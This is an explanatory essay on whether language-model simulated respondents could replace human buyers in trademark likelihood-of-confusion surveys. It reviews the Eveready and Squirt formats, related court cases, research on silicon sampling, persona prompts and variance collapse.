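# Can language models stand in for human judges of perception and confusion?

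## What a confusion survey measures and what a simulated respondent is

A trademark confusion survey, usually made for a lawsuit, estimates how many buyers of a product would mistake who makes it. American litigants have relied on such surveys for more than half a century. Since about 2022, researchers have been asking large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer surveys as if they were people. At least one startup sells marketers interviews with simulated customers.

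No published study appears to have put a litigated confusion survey to a language model, so the evidence on whether a model could replace the buyers surveyed comes from studies of related tasks, namely opinion polls, purchase-intent surveys and psychology experiments. AI developers are making a similar substitution, using model judges (language models that score the outputs of other AI systems) for work that human raters used to do.

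### Trademarks and likelihood of confusion

A trademark is a word, phrase, symbol or design that identifies the source of goods and distinguishes them from other sellers' goods. Colours, sounds and smells can also qualify. In *Trademark Surveys*, Diamond and Franklyn (2014) write that the law protects mark owners from rivals who would trade on their reputation, and protects buyers, who use marks as a shortcut. Someone who liked a toothpaste can find it again by name without researching who made it. The shortcut fails if another firm can sell under a name that buyers mistake for the original.

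To win an infringement case, the owner of the earlier (senior) mark must show that the later (junior) mark is "likely to cause confusion, or to cause mistake, or to deceive". In practice, this means an appreciable number of ordinary buyers would probably mistake the product's source, sponsorship or affiliation. Each federal appeals court has its own list of factors for deciding this, but every list includes how similar the marks are, how close the goods are, how strong the senior mark is, and whether anyone has actually been confused.

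Judges give similarity a lot of weight, but it is only evidence of what buyers believe, which is the actual question. Diamond and Franklyn illustrate the difference with a 1988 dispute between McDonald's and a company planning a motel chain called McSleep Inns. Anyone can see where the "Mc" comes from, but travellers might or might not think that McDonald's runs or licenses the motels, depending on how the company uses the name. A language model that rates how alike two names look therefore does not measure confusion.

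Direct evidence of what buyers believe is hard to get. Misdirected letters and testimony from confused customers carry weight, but a trademark owner may sue before the junior product has sold, and people who were fooled often never find out. Surveys can supply the missing evidence. By one count that Diamond and Franklyn cite, reported cases contained 18 surveys between 1946 and 1960, and 742 between 1991 and 2005. Even so, when the legal scholar Barton Beebe studied 331 federal opinions from 2000 to 2004, he found that only 65 discussed a survey.

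### The parts of a survey

*Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence written for American judges, uses an invented toothpaste called Goldgate as an example. If the maker of Colgate sued and an expert surveyed dentists, the survey would have six parts.

- The universe is the population whose beliefs matter to the case: here dentists, more often the likely buyers of a product.
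- The stimulus is what respondents see or hear, such as the Goldgate box, a web page or an advertisement.
- The question asks who makes or sponsors the product, either with only the junior product in view (the Eveready format) or with both marks (the Squirt format).
- The control group sees a similar product without the disputed feature, perhaps the same box under another name.
- Coding turns answers in people's own words into counts, so somebody has to decide whether "the Colgate people, I guess" is a confused answer.
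- Inference carries the percentage from the people in the sample to the universe, with a margin of error.

The universe, or the population a survey should sample, depends on the legal theory. In forward confusion, buyers think the junior product comes from the senior firm, as when Adidas alleged that shoppers would take a Skechers shoe for its Stan Smith. Giri and Herscovici (2023), in *The Use of Surveys in Lanham Act Cases*, explain that the right respondents are then the junior firm's customers and prospects, since only they could have bought the junior product by mistake. In reverse confusion, buyers think the senior product comes from the junior firm. The small company behind FyreTV, the senior firm in its case, claimed that people would connect its name with Amazon's newer Fire TV. A survey for that claim needs the senior firm's customers.

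The control group matters because people give "confused" answers for reasons unrelated to the mark. Some guess, some name the best-known brand in the category, and some follow a hint in the question. In one case that Diamond and colleagues cite, 51.9% of the test group gave confused answers, but so did 26.5% of the control group. Net confusion, the difference, was 25.4 points, so about half of the raw figure was noise. Simulated respondents can match the net figure only if their rates for both groups are right or are off by the same amount.

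### How a language model answers as a person

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an option other than the most likely one. Because the probabilities depend on all the earlier text, a description of a person placed at the start shifts the answer that follows.

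*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The researcher writes a set of persona prompts, which tell the model whom to imitate. Each call to the model counts as one person's answer, and the researcher adds up the answers. For Goldgate, a persona prompt might describe a 52-year-old dentist in Ohio with twenty years in practice. The researcher would add a picture or description of the box, ask who makes it, record the reply, and repeat with the next persona. If 18 of 100 replies name the maker of Colgate, the simulated confusion rate is 18%. Papers also call simulated respondents silicon samples, synthetic consumers or digital twins.

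The idea goes back to Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, whose work appeared in a journal the following year. They used GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had released in 2020. From real participants in large American political surveys they built short first-person backstories ("Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white") and had the model complete each one with a survey answer. The aim was to correct for the fact that the people who write the internet are not a fair sample of voters. In their notation, with V for a vote and B for a backstory, the share of the population voting a given way is

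P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

summed over all backstories. A real survey supplies P(B), the mix of people. The model supplies P(V | B), how people of each kind answer. So a good set of personas fixes the first term only, and everything then rests on whether the model has the second one right.

Argyle and colleagues named that property algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social context in a model mirror those in human groups. They proposed four criteria for it. The model's text should pass for human; readers should be able to infer the backstory from the text; the text should follow naturally from the prompt; and the links between attitudes, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data. In one test, 2,873 people read short lists of words describing Democrats or Republicans, and judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's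 lists to be written by people. Argyle and colleagues limited their argument to American politics and did not claim that the model could simulate a particular individual.

In economics, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) proposed a similar idea, *Homo silicus*, as a companion to *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. *Homo silicus* is a model of a person that researchers can give preferences, place in a situation and observe. A 2026 revision of the paper uses a scenario from a 1986 study, in which about 82% of people thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 the scenario with six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and four price rises. They collected 100 answers at temperature 1 for each of the 24 combinations.

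The answers moved in sensible directions. Left-leaning personas always called the original price rise unfair or very unfair, conservative and libertarian ones were more tolerant, and larger rises drew more disapproval. But in about half of the combinations all 100 answers were identical, so the last 99 calls added no information. Real people who share a political label presumably disagree sometimes about whether raising the price of a shovel is fair.

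### Three meanings of "substitute"

The claim that a model can substitute for human respondents might mean that it predicts the average human answer, that it reproduces the spread of answers and which people give which, or that its output can serve as evidence when nobody has asked any humans. People easily mix up these meanings, but support for one is weak support for the others.

The method does best on averages. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes work by Maier and colleagues, with the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive, on 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products. A model wrote its reaction to each idea in free text, and software placed that text on a rating scale by comparing it with reference statements. The resulting rankings of purchase intent reached about 90% of the reliability that people show when they answer twice. Results are less consistent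 elsewhere. For a large European social survey, the same overview reports a median correlation between simulated and real country averages of −0.03 when the prompt did not name the country and 0.52 when it did.

Reproducing the spread of human answers is harder. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports a simple demonstration in which a model trained to follow instructions gave answer A in all 200 separate calls. When asked instead to describe the distribution of answers, the model correctly gave 70% A and 30% B. If the same thing happened in a trademark case in which 30% of buyers are confused, the simulated survey would show a confusion rate of zero, while asking the model directly for the rate might produce the right figure. That figure would be a forecast, though, with no individual respondents whose answers or reasons anyone could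 examine.

Newer models still have this problem. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a fast and a slow method of simulating samples with GPT 5.4. The fast method was at least as accurate and much cheaper, but the samples from both still differed meaningfully from the human samples.

For a yes-or-no question, the percentage confused determines the spread of answers, but it doesn't show which respondents are confused. If new dentists are confused by the name Goldgate and experienced ones are not, the result depends on how many of each are in the universe. A model that matches the overall rate by luck will then be wrong when that mix changes.

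Even if a model has matched a hundred past surveys, using its answers as the only evidence on a new question assumes that the question resembles the old ones in whatever way made the model succeed. Checking that assumption takes a human survey, which is then the better evidence. Horton and colleagues agree that findings from simulations still need confirmation with people, and they see the main use of simulations as cheap pilots that show which experiments are worth running. Sarstedt, Adler and colleagues (2024) reached much the same position for consumer research in *Using large language models to generate silicon samples*. They reviewed 28 articles with 285 comparisons between simulated and human samples, found mixed results, and saw the most promise in pretests and pilot studies.

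### Reliability and validity

Survey researchers have separate words for the ways in which a measurement can fail.

Reliability is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result. If 20% of a random sample of 400 dentists think the makers of Colgate make Goldgate, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so repeated surveys would mostly land near 20%. The coding of open-ended answers can also be unreliable. In a false-advertising case between Coca-Cola and Tropicana, the plaintiff's expert concluded from such answers that 43% of respondents had taken away the disputed message, but the judge read the same answers and counted no more than 15%.

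Construct validity is whether a measure captures the thing it is named after. In *Smith v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2008), a survey asked which "company or store" respondents thought "puts out this shirt". Diamond and colleagues point out that this wording steers respondents toward a company or store when they might otherwise have thought of an individual or a website. Some answers may therefore reflect readiness to name a company when asked for one, rather than confusion.

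A result has external validity if it holds beyond the people and setting of the study. For example, a survey about running shoes that recruits at running events will reach people who know the brands unusually well. It will probably overstate how strongly a shoe's design works as a trademark, by an unknown amount.

A simulated respondent can be reliable without being accurate. The model that answered A 200 times out of 200 was perfectly reliable and wrong about three people in ten. More calls will shrink the margin of error for the model's output to almost nothing, but they won't reduce the uncertainty about buyers.

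### Why confusion surveys are a hard test

Unlike most academic surveys, a litigation survey is nearly always read by someone paid to find fault with it. Diamond and colleagues advise that the opposing side should generally get the raw data on request, including the answers of excluded respondents and the reasons for excluding them, so that a rival expert can rerun the analysis. Objections can be very specific. One court rejected a survey partly because some interviews had apparently taken place in a bowling alley, within earshot of people waiting their turn. Another doubted a survey because the expert seemed not to have read the free-text answers, which included "cool" and "LOL".

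A simulated survey would give the rival expert new choices to criticize. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four: which model the researcher uses, the temperature or amount of reasoning, how much demographic detail goes into the persona, and how the model gives its answers on the response scale. Each can change how well the output matches human data, and none has an agreed right setting. However, the experiments in Horton and colleagues took minutes and cost very little, so the rival expert could rerun a simulated survey under dozens of settings in a few hours, which no one could do with a survey of 400 dentists.

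The other difficulty is that the model often has to reproduce the answers of a minority who are mistaken. Diamond and colleagues note that the relevant figure is often around 20%, as opposed to 5%, 40% or 60%. A simulation that was off by three or four points might therefore still be useful, whereas an election poll needs more precision because 49% and 51% mean different winners. But at 20%, a model that always gives the most common answer would be right about four buyers in five and miss all the confusion the court wants to know about. The confused buyers are also wrong about a fact, while most successes of simulated respondents so far concern answers that can't be wrong, such as a voter's preference or a shopper's interest in a new soap.

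## How the Eveready and Squirt surveys work and where they fail

The two leading formats for confusion surveys are named after appeals court cases. An Eveready survey shows respondents only the junior product, while a Squirt survey shows them both brands. Anyone checking simulated respondents against human ones would probably start with results from these formats, but courts and scholars disagree about what those results measure.

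### The Eveready survey

Union Carbide sold batteries, flashlights and bulbs under the name EVEREADY. In 1969 another company began importing desk lamps and miniature bulbs labelled "Ever-Ready", and Union Carbide sued. Its expert ran one survey on the lamps and one on the bulbs. The Northern District of Illinois recorded the survey questions in its trial opinion, *Union Carbide Corporation v. Ever-Ready Inc* (1975).

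Interviewers for the lamp survey screened out people who worked in the lamp or bulb industries and questioned 1,009 others. They showed each person a picture of the lamp and asked, "Who do you think puts out the lamp shown here?" and then "What makes you think so?" Last, they asked for the names of any other products "put out by the same concern".

Only six people (0.6%) named Union Carbide, but another 551 (54.6%) answered the last question with things Union Carbide made, such as batteries or flashlights. The expert counted all 557 as confused, reasoning that a buyer can be wrong about where a product comes from without knowing the company's name. Lawyers call this principle the anonymous source doctrine. Under it, someone who credits the lamp to "the battery people" has made the mistake that trademark law tries to prevent.

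The trial judge gave the surveys "little, if any, weight". In the bulb survey, about 600 of 1,014 people answered "ever ready" to the first question and explained that they had read it on the pack. The judge thought this proved only that they could read. The judge also thought the last question suggested answers to respondents. Of 179 respondents who first said they didn't know who made the bulbs, 48 later answered "batteries" or "flashlights", and the expert counted them as confused too.

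The Seventh Circuit reversed in 1976. In its opinion, available on Justia, the court treated those 48 answers as consistent with people having an anonymous company in mind from the start. The judges added that they would have hesitated to overturn the trial court without the surveys. The 48 answers fit both readings, and nothing in the survey could show which was right.

A control group might have shown whether the fame of the battery brand inflated the lamp survey's result. Jerre Swann, a retired trademark lawyer who commissioned many such surveys, argues in *A History of the Evolution of Likelihood of Confusion Methodologies* (The Trademark Reporter, 2023) that it did. The words "ever ready" make people think of batteries, whoever they believe made the lamp. Swann thinks Union Carbide would have won anyway, because the names were almost identical and nearly everyone knew the older one.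 The lamp survey nonetheless became the model that courts and the trademark office prefer.

The script has since grown to three sets of questions, as Beebe, Germano and colleagues (2023) describe in *Consumer Uncertainty in Trademark Law*: who puts out the product, whether that company is affiliated or connected with another, and whether another company approved or sponsored the product. After each answer, the interviewer asks for the reason.

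Those reasons give the format some support. In a dispute over the name FACEMAIL, respondents who mentioned Facebook pointed to the similar names. In surveys for Adidas, at least 35% of respondents named Adidas as the maker of shoes with two or four stripes, and many gave the stripes as their reason. Swann calls such results self-validating, though he accepts that people sometimes invent reasons afterwards and that their explanations can't replace a control. Also, an answer like "the stripes" explains why Adidas came to mind, but a person can be reminded of Adidas without believing that it made the shoe.

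### The Squirt survey

In 1978, Seven-Up launched a lemonade called Quirst. Squirt, a grapefruit soft drink, had been on the market since the 1930s. Its maker commissioned two surveys, which the Eighth Circuit's *Squirtco v. Seven-Up Company* (1980) describes in a footnote.

In Chicago, where Quirst was not on sale, interviewers approached women aged 25 and over as they left department stores. They played each woman four radio advertisements, for Squirt, Quirst, Lysol disinfectant and Kraft cheese. They then asked, "Do you think SQUIRT and QUIRST are put out by the same company or ..." and, after she answered, "What makes you think that?" In Phoenix, where Quirst had been on sale for about six weeks, interviewers asked the same two questions of women who had bought soft drinks that day, without playing the advertisements.

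In Chicago 34% of 152 respondents said "same company", and in Phoenix 23% of 476 did. Seven-Up argued that the lower figure in Phoenix showed Quirst acquiring an identity of its own. But the counts suggest the figure was lower because more people declined to guess. The question didn't offer "don't know" as an answer, yet 11% of respondents volunteered it in Chicago and 43% did in Phoenix. Among people who gave an opinion, about 38% in Chicago and 41% in Phoenix said "same company".

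The trial court made its own count rather than using the 23%. It counted 61 people in Phoenix who said "same company" and gave a confused reason, then added 53 who said "different companies" but whose reasons, in the court's view, revealed confusion. The total was 114 of 476, or about 24%. That was close to the original figure, but nearly half of the people counted had answered "different companies" to the main question. Seven-Up objected to turning favourable answers into unfavourable ones.

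Seven-Up also objected that "same company" was in one sense a correct answer, because the two drinks shared a bottler in Phoenix. Its other complaint was that the surveys used only sound, whereas shoppers pick soft drinks by sight.

Seven-Up also had a rival study, in which researchers asked Phoenix shoppers who had used coupons for non-cola soft drinks to name, without looking, the brand they had just bought. Of the 70 who said Squirt, three had Quirst in their bags, which the court treated as a confusion rate of 4.3%. Seven-Up's expert wanted to divide by all 175 respondents, which would give 1.7%.

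The purchase study and the Phoenix survey concerned the same two names in the same city, and their results differed by a factor of five or more. Both results could be right, because a shopper may know that she bought Quirst and still think the Squirt company makes it, which the law also treats as confusion. But the gap means that a Squirt survey can't measure how many people will buy the wrong drink. The Eighth Circuit upheld the order against Quirst, though it said it might well have decided the facts differently.

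Later Squirt surveys usually show the products, side by side or one after the other, and offer "don't know" as an answer. Critics still object that the format makes respondents artificially aware of both marks. Asking whether two products have the same maker may suggest a link that shoppers would not have thought of.

### When each format fits

An Eveready survey depends on memory, since respondents can only name a senior mark they already know. A Squirt survey shows respondents the senior mark, so it can be used for less familiar marks, provided that buyers would encounter the two together in the market. Swann argues that buyers have no occasion to confuse the marks if they neither remember the senior one nor see it near the junior one.

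His early rules for using each format, which he has since revised, were stricter. He reserved the Eveready format for "top of mind" marks, meaning brands that people name first when someone mentions the product category. For the Squirt format, he asked only whether buyers would meet the marks close together in place or time.

For Eveready surveys, Swann now treats the similarity of the marks as being as important as how easily people recall the senior one. A very similar junior name can remind people of a brand that few would think of unaided. His main evidence is an experiment by the survey expert Hal Poret on Kix, a breakfast cereal that only 3% of people named without help. When Poret showed respondents an invented snack bar called Kixx, 25% gave answers that counted as confused. Swann suggests that the rarity of the name made it easier to retrieve. For Squirt surveys, he now wants the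 products to compete with each other. Shaving gel and razor blades, for example, may sit on the same shelf but don't compete.

Beebe and colleagues note that the owner of a little-known mark will usually avoid an Eveready survey, because few respondents would name the mark, while the owner of a famous mark will strongly prefer one. This makes it hard to learn from court cases how the formats compare. Swann knows of no Squirt survey on a mark that buyers readily remember. The experiments by Beebe and colleagues covered both formats but used different products for each, so they don't show how much the two formats would disagree about the same pair of marks.

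### How sure respondents are

Both formats normally record what respondents believe but not how strongly they believe it. In a commentary for a later issue of The Trademark Reporter, Beebe and his co-authors imagine a cleaner called AJAR that is not yet in shops and whose name resembles the established brand AJAX. A respondent who sees the two side by side can't know whether one company makes both. The sensible answer is "don't know", yet few respondents in such surveys choose it. Many people would rather guess than admit they have no opinion.

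To find out how much respondents guess, Beebe and colleagues rebuilt surveys around real disputes and asked people how sure they were of their answers. They recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

Their Squirt experiment used two flavoured vodkas, Johnny Love and Pucker, which each had a pair of lips on the packaging. In one group, 102 people saw the bottles side by side and answered "same company", "different companies" or "don't know". Those who chose one of the first two then said whether they were just guessing or thought their answer was somewhat likely to be right, very likely to be right or definitely right. In a second group, 99 people answered the same question on a seven-point scale from "definitely same company" to "definitely different companies".

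Beebe and colleagues' Eveready experiment used Winebud, a proposed wine brand that Anheuser-Busch, the maker of Budweiser beer, had opposed before the trademark office's appeal board. An expert in that dispute surveyed 400 people and counted 24% as confused, which the board found convincing. Beebe and colleagues put similar questions to 1,034 people who had bought wine in the past year. As in the original survey, anyone who mentioned Anheuser-Busch or one of its brands in any of the three answers counted as confused. After each answer, respondents rated how likely it was to be correct.

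| Experiment by Beebe and colleagues | Respondents | Counted as confused in the usual way | Confused and "very likely" or "definitely" right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirt, with follow-up question | 102 | 24.5% | 15.7% |
| Squirt, with seven-point scale | 99 | 35.4% | 19.2% |
| Eveready, with follow-up question | 1,034 | 17.7% | 3.7% |

The most striking result is for Winebud, where 81 of the 183 people who counted as confused said they were just guessing, 64 thought their answer only somewhat likely to be right, and two were definite. The vodka groups were much smaller, and in the first of them the drop from 24.5% to 15.7% amounts to nine people.

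None of these experiments had a control product, because the aim was to compare ways of asking, so the percentages are not net confusion. A control would have removed any guesses that people make whatever the product is called. The Winebud survey probably also collected many guesses of "Budweiser" prompted by the letters "bud", which a control wouldn't remove.

Whether weak beliefs should count is partly a legal question. Beebe and colleagues think courts should count only the top two levels of certainty. They argue that firmly held beliefs are more likely to affect what people buy, and that a trademark owner has to prove confusion to be more likely than not. The second argument is less convincing. The standard of proof concerns how sure the court must be, and a court can be very sure that many buyers are half-convinced. A shopper who thinks it "somewhat likely" that Budweiser makes a wine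 might still choose it for that reason. Beebe and colleagues reply that an owner who relies on weak beliefs should have to show why shopping conditions would strengthen them, since a shop usually offers clues that a survey leaves out.

People who are confused are sometimes certain. In an experiment for Coca-Cola's case against Chero-Cola, decided in 1921, the psychologist Richard Paynter showed people 20 slips of paper with brand names on them, including Coca-Cola. He then gave them 40 slips and had them sort the names by whether they had seen them before and how certain they were. Chero-Cola was among the new names, and 28% mistook it for Coca-Cola. Of those, 81.8% said they were "absolutely certain". Paynter tested memory for a name rather than beliefs about companies, so the result isn't comparable with Winebud's. But it shows that a survey can still find confusion when it measures certainty.

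Asking people how certain they are also relies on their reports about their own minds. In *Fourteenth Trademark Scholars' Roundtable, part 3 (Evidence)*, the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet (2023) noted Laura Heymann's suggestion that trademark researchers could instead set up a mock purchase and infer confusion from what people choose. Website designers do something similar when they watch people use a site instead of asking how they would use it. Seven-Up's study in Phoenix looked at real purchases, but it could detect only people who misremembered which brand they had bought.

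### What respondents think "affiliation" means

A respondent may be completely sure of an answer and still have misunderstood the question. The later parts of an Eveready survey ask about affiliation, connection, approval and sponsorship, but the interviewer doesn't explain those words. Tushnet is working on this problem with Stephan Tontrup and Christopher Sprigman, one of Beebe's co-authors. *IPSC Breakout Session 3 Trademark Confusion & Consumer Perception*, her notes from an August 2026 conference, outlines the project but doesn't report results.

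Her example is a lemon-lime drink from the brand Poppi that reminds someone of Sprite. If asked whether there is a connection between the two, that person could reasonably say yes, because one reminded them of the other. In the legal sense, a connection would be some relationship between the companies. The survey would count this person as mistaken about the market when they had only used "connection" in its ordinary sense.

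Tushnet, Sprigman and Tontrup propose teaching respondents the legal meanings before asking the questions. Surveys on whether a term is a brand name or generic already include a short lesson and a test on the difference. They would also let respondents say that a product refers to a trademark or its owner, so that people who notice an allusion can report it.

Another scholar at the session, Betsy Rosenblatt, said that even experts get affiliation and approval wrong, which raises the question of what the lesson should teach. Another, Lisa Ramsey, worried about the word "approval". Training would also make respondents less like ordinary shoppers, who have had no such lesson, but this matters little if the untrained answers mostly reflect a misunderstanding. Without results, nobody can say how much the training would change a confusion rate.

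### The Jack Daniel's survey

In 2014 VIP Products introduced Bad Spaniels, a squeaky dog toy shaped like a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle, and Jack Daniel's has fought the product for more than a decade. According to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Rules that Dilution Is Mark by Mark*, the label replaced "Old No. 7" with "Old No. 2" and gave the contents as "43% POO BY VOL." Jack Daniel's commissioned a survey of potential buyers, and 29% of them counted as confused.

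Keyes (2025), in *Jack Daniel's Remand, Part I*, describes how the courts treated that figure. In 2018 the trial judge gave the survey "prevailing weight" and found that the toy infringed. In 2023 the Supreme Court considered how far the law protects parodies that also serve as brand names. It ruled for Jack Daniel's on that point and sent the case back. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote a separate opinion about the survey.

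She was concerned that some respondents wrongly believed that every parody needs permission from the brand it mocks. One was sure that the toy company "had to get" permission from Jack Daniel's. Another thought that Jack Daniel's would "hold the patent", so the toy maker would have to ask. If such answers decided cases, she warned, companies rich enough to pay for surveys could block parodies of themselves. Analysis Group's *Confusing?* reports that in her opinion, which Justice Samuel Alito joined, she told courts not to give surveys "uncritical or undue weight".

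In January 2025 the same judge gave the same survey "little weight" because it might not have accounted for the toy being a parody, and found no likelihood of confusion. VIP then appealed a separate finding, that the toy would harm the whiskey's reputation, and won in August 2026. According to Fox Rothschild's *Ninth Circuit Rules That a Parodic Dog Toy Does Not Dilute* (2026), the appeal didn't involve the confusion ruling.

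The percentage stayed at 29%, but the judge's view of the answers behind it had changed. It seems better not to count respondents who assumed that VIP had permission. Their mistake came from a belief about the law, not from the toy, and they would presumably have said the same of any parody, however obvious. The argument for counting them is that the law covers confusion about approval, and they did wrongly think that Jack Daniel's had approved the toy. But Sotomayor cited only two answers, which is too few to show how much of the 29% rested on that mistake. Keyes thinks there are compelling arguments that Sotomayor's concern was unjustified.

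### What a model has matched when it matches a survey

Suppose a researcher shows the Bad Spaniels toy to a model under several hundred persona prompts, and 29% of the simulated respondents name Jack Daniel's, exactly matching the survey's headline result. The same output would have looked like good evidence of confusion in 2018 and very little evidence in 2025.

For Winebud, it isn't clear which number the model should match. The original expert found 24%, the repeat found 17.7%, and only 3.7% of people were confident. A model that returned 4% would fail a test against the original survey, yet it might be closer to what wine buyers believe. A model that returned 24% might have learned to guess as people do when a researcher is waiting for an answer. A comparison with past surveys can show that a model predicts survey results, but not that it measures confusion. Its construct validity can't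 exceed that of the surveys it copies unless someone also checks it against other evidence, such as what people buy.

Human surveys can also disagree. When Beebe and colleagues repeated a survey on whether "Pretzel Crisps" is a brand name or a generic term, 27% of the group that got the conventional question said "brand name", compared with 55% in the original. The two samples gave almost the same answers on easier names such as Sun Chips (97.5% and 96%). Beebe and colleagues suspect that people answered less consistently about the disputed term because their opinions about it were weak, but they can't prove it, and their group had only 81 people. If they are right, survey results will be least stable on the close questions that people go to court over. A model that matched one of the Pretzel Crisps surveys could miss the other by 28 points.

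Court decisions, like surveys, are a flawed yardstick, but for a different reason. At the 2026 conference that Tushnet attended, Thomas Reichert presented a study in which a language model read about 11,000 confusion opinions and recorded how each court had assessed the usual factors. Two of those factors, the similarity of the marks and the closeness of the goods, were enough to predict 93.5% of outcomes. A model could therefore predict verdicts very well by rating how alike the names and products are, without representing any buyer's beliefs.

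Defenders of surveys can answer that courts need some common measure, even an imperfect one. A review of Diamond and Franklyn's work in the online journal Jotwell sums up the traditional view by asking how else anyone would find out whether the typical consumer is confused. The alternative may be the judge's own intuition. Courts also compare each percentage with earlier ones, as the Seventh Circuit did when it compared Union Carbide's 55% with figures between 11% and 25% that other courts had accepted. If every Eveready survey overstated confusion by the same amount, judges could correct for it by setting a higher threshold, and the surveys would still rank cases correctly by how much confusion they involved.

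The available evidence doesn't suggest that the error is so regular. Counting only confident answers cut the confusion rate by about a third in the first vodka group and by almost four-fifths for Winebud. The two experiments differed in both format and product, so we can't tell which caused the difference, but a single correction wouldn't have worked for both experiments. If Swann is right about the lamp survey, the most famous brands also get the most inflated figures when there is no control. Litigants also choose the survey format, usually with the result in mind.

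Even so, the need for a common measure could make simulated surveys useful. If courts keep relying on Eveready surveys, a party deciding whether to sue or settle will want to know what one would find. A model could forecast the result even if people still disagree about what the percentage means, and the party could check the forecast by running the survey.

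## Whom the model imitates: populations, personas and lost variation

A forecast of a confusion survey has to cover the right people. In an ordinary infringement case, those are potential buyers of the junior product, and a survey of anyone else proves little, however carefully the expert ran it.

Experts therefore screen respondents before showing them anything. In a dispute between the bag maker LeSportsac and Kmart, the survey included only people who had bought a lightweight, soft-sided bag or piece of luggage in the previous two years. According to the market-research magazine Quirk's, respondents also had to say what kinds of stores they used, so that nobody could argue that LeSportsac's buyers and Kmart's customers were different people.

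The right universe can also change with the question. In *American Luggage Works v. United States Trunk Co.* (1957), a suitcase maker offered one poll to prove both that its design had come to signify a single source and that people were likely to confuse the two firms' bags. The Massachusetts federal court said it was "by no means clear" that the same universe suited both questions. The same objection applies to a firm that puts every client's question to one panel of simulated customers.

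With persona prompts, a researcher can quickly simulate a thousand people who bought a soft-sided bag last year, but the model has to fill in everything the prompts leave out, such as which bags each buyer has handled and whether she has heard of LeSportsac. It draws these details from whatever its training text associates with the description. The sample may therefore have the right ages and incomes but the brand knowledge of people who write about luggage online. An expert who recruits the wrong humans can often find out by asking them where they shop, whereas asking a simulated respondent only produces another simulated answer.

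### Three ways to describe a buyer

Most studies give the model demographic facts such as age, sex, education and job, but these are weak predictors of how a particular person will answer. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. Always guessing the most common answer to a question was right 46.6% of the time, and a statistical model trained on the respondents' demographics was right 47.0% of the time.

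Models imitate people much more accurately when given long interviews with them than when given only their demographics. Park and colleagues, in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), built simulations of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews and had them answer the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The simulations reproduced participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives a figure of about 70% for versions that had only demographics, so the interviews added about 15 points.

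The 85% figure measures how often the model matches people's answers relative to how often people repeat their own. If people repeat themselves 80% of the time and the model matches 68% of their answers, it scores 68/80, or 85%. This is an average, and scores vary widely between questions. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, Park and colleagues report 45% on a question about space spending and 91% on one about health spending. Even on health spending, the correlation between predicted and real answers was only 0.36. When most people agree, a model can match most answers by predicting the popular one for nearly everyone, while doing badly at identifying the people who disagree. In confusion surveys, too, most people usually give the same answer.

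Interviewing 1,052 people for two hours each takes about 2,100 hours, and a litigant with access to that many buyers could show them the product instead. Interviews make more sense for a panel that will be used in many later cases, though a conversation about someone's life may never cover which toothpastes they remember.

An easier option is to give the model the person's existing answers to other questions. Ku and colleagues gave three models five demographic facts and 28 real answers from each person, and had them predict that person's answers to 14 other questions. Qwen3.5 27B got 52.1% right, gpt-oss 120B 51.3% and Gemma3 27B 47.6%. A conventional machine-learning method with the same inputs, trained on about 960 other respondents, got 58.3%. The language models had no such training, so Qwen's result, about six points lower, is respectable, but it is only five or six points better than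 guessing the most common answer.

Researchers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on real survey responses. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) cites work by Kim and Lee in which a model fine-tuned on the General Social Survey filled in missing answers well but did less well on questions that had never been in the survey. A confusion survey about a new product always involves a new question of this kind.

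### Variance collapse

However the researcher describes them, simulated respondents tend to differ from one another less than people do. This variance collapse was severe in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, which used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporeans who had taken part in the World Values Survey. Over 27 questions, the simulated averages had a moderate error of about 0.4 of a human standard deviation. But the simulated answers were much less spread out, with a standard deviation only 23–24% of the human one. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), real Singaporeans gave benefits fraud an average of 2.5, while the simulated ones all answered 1.

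A pollster who wants an average on a ten-point scale can live with some of this, because answers can bunch around the average without moving it. That can't happen with a yes-or-no question. If a share *p* of people are confused, the standard deviation is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)),

so the spread can shrink only if *p* moves towards 0 or 1. At 25% confusion the standard deviation is 0.43. A simulation that kept 24% of that spread, as in Singapore, would have a standard deviation of about 0.10 and a confusion rate of about 1%. The Singapore ratio comes from rating scales, so this is an illustration and not a prediction. Yes-or-no opinion polls have the same problem, but a model that exaggerates the majority in a poll at least names the right winner, whereas a confusion survey is about the size of the minority.

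Suppose that each of 100 buyers has a 25% chance of being confused. A simulator that always gives each buyer's most likely answer will report 0% confusion. One that draws each answer at random from the correct probabilities will report about 25%, usually between 17% and 33%. But if the simulator wrongly puts each buyer's chance of confusion at 2%, it will report about 2% even with random draws.

Suppose instead that 25 of the buyers have a 90% chance of being confused and the other 75 have a 3% chance. The expected rate is still about 25%. A simulator that always gives the most likely answer will now report 25% too, because it can distinguish the two kinds of buyer. The error from always choosing the most likely answer therefore depends on what the persona says. If the persona contains whatever makes someone mistake Goldgate for a Colgate product, the method works. Age and income probably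 don't contain it, so every buyer looks like the 25% buyer in the first example.

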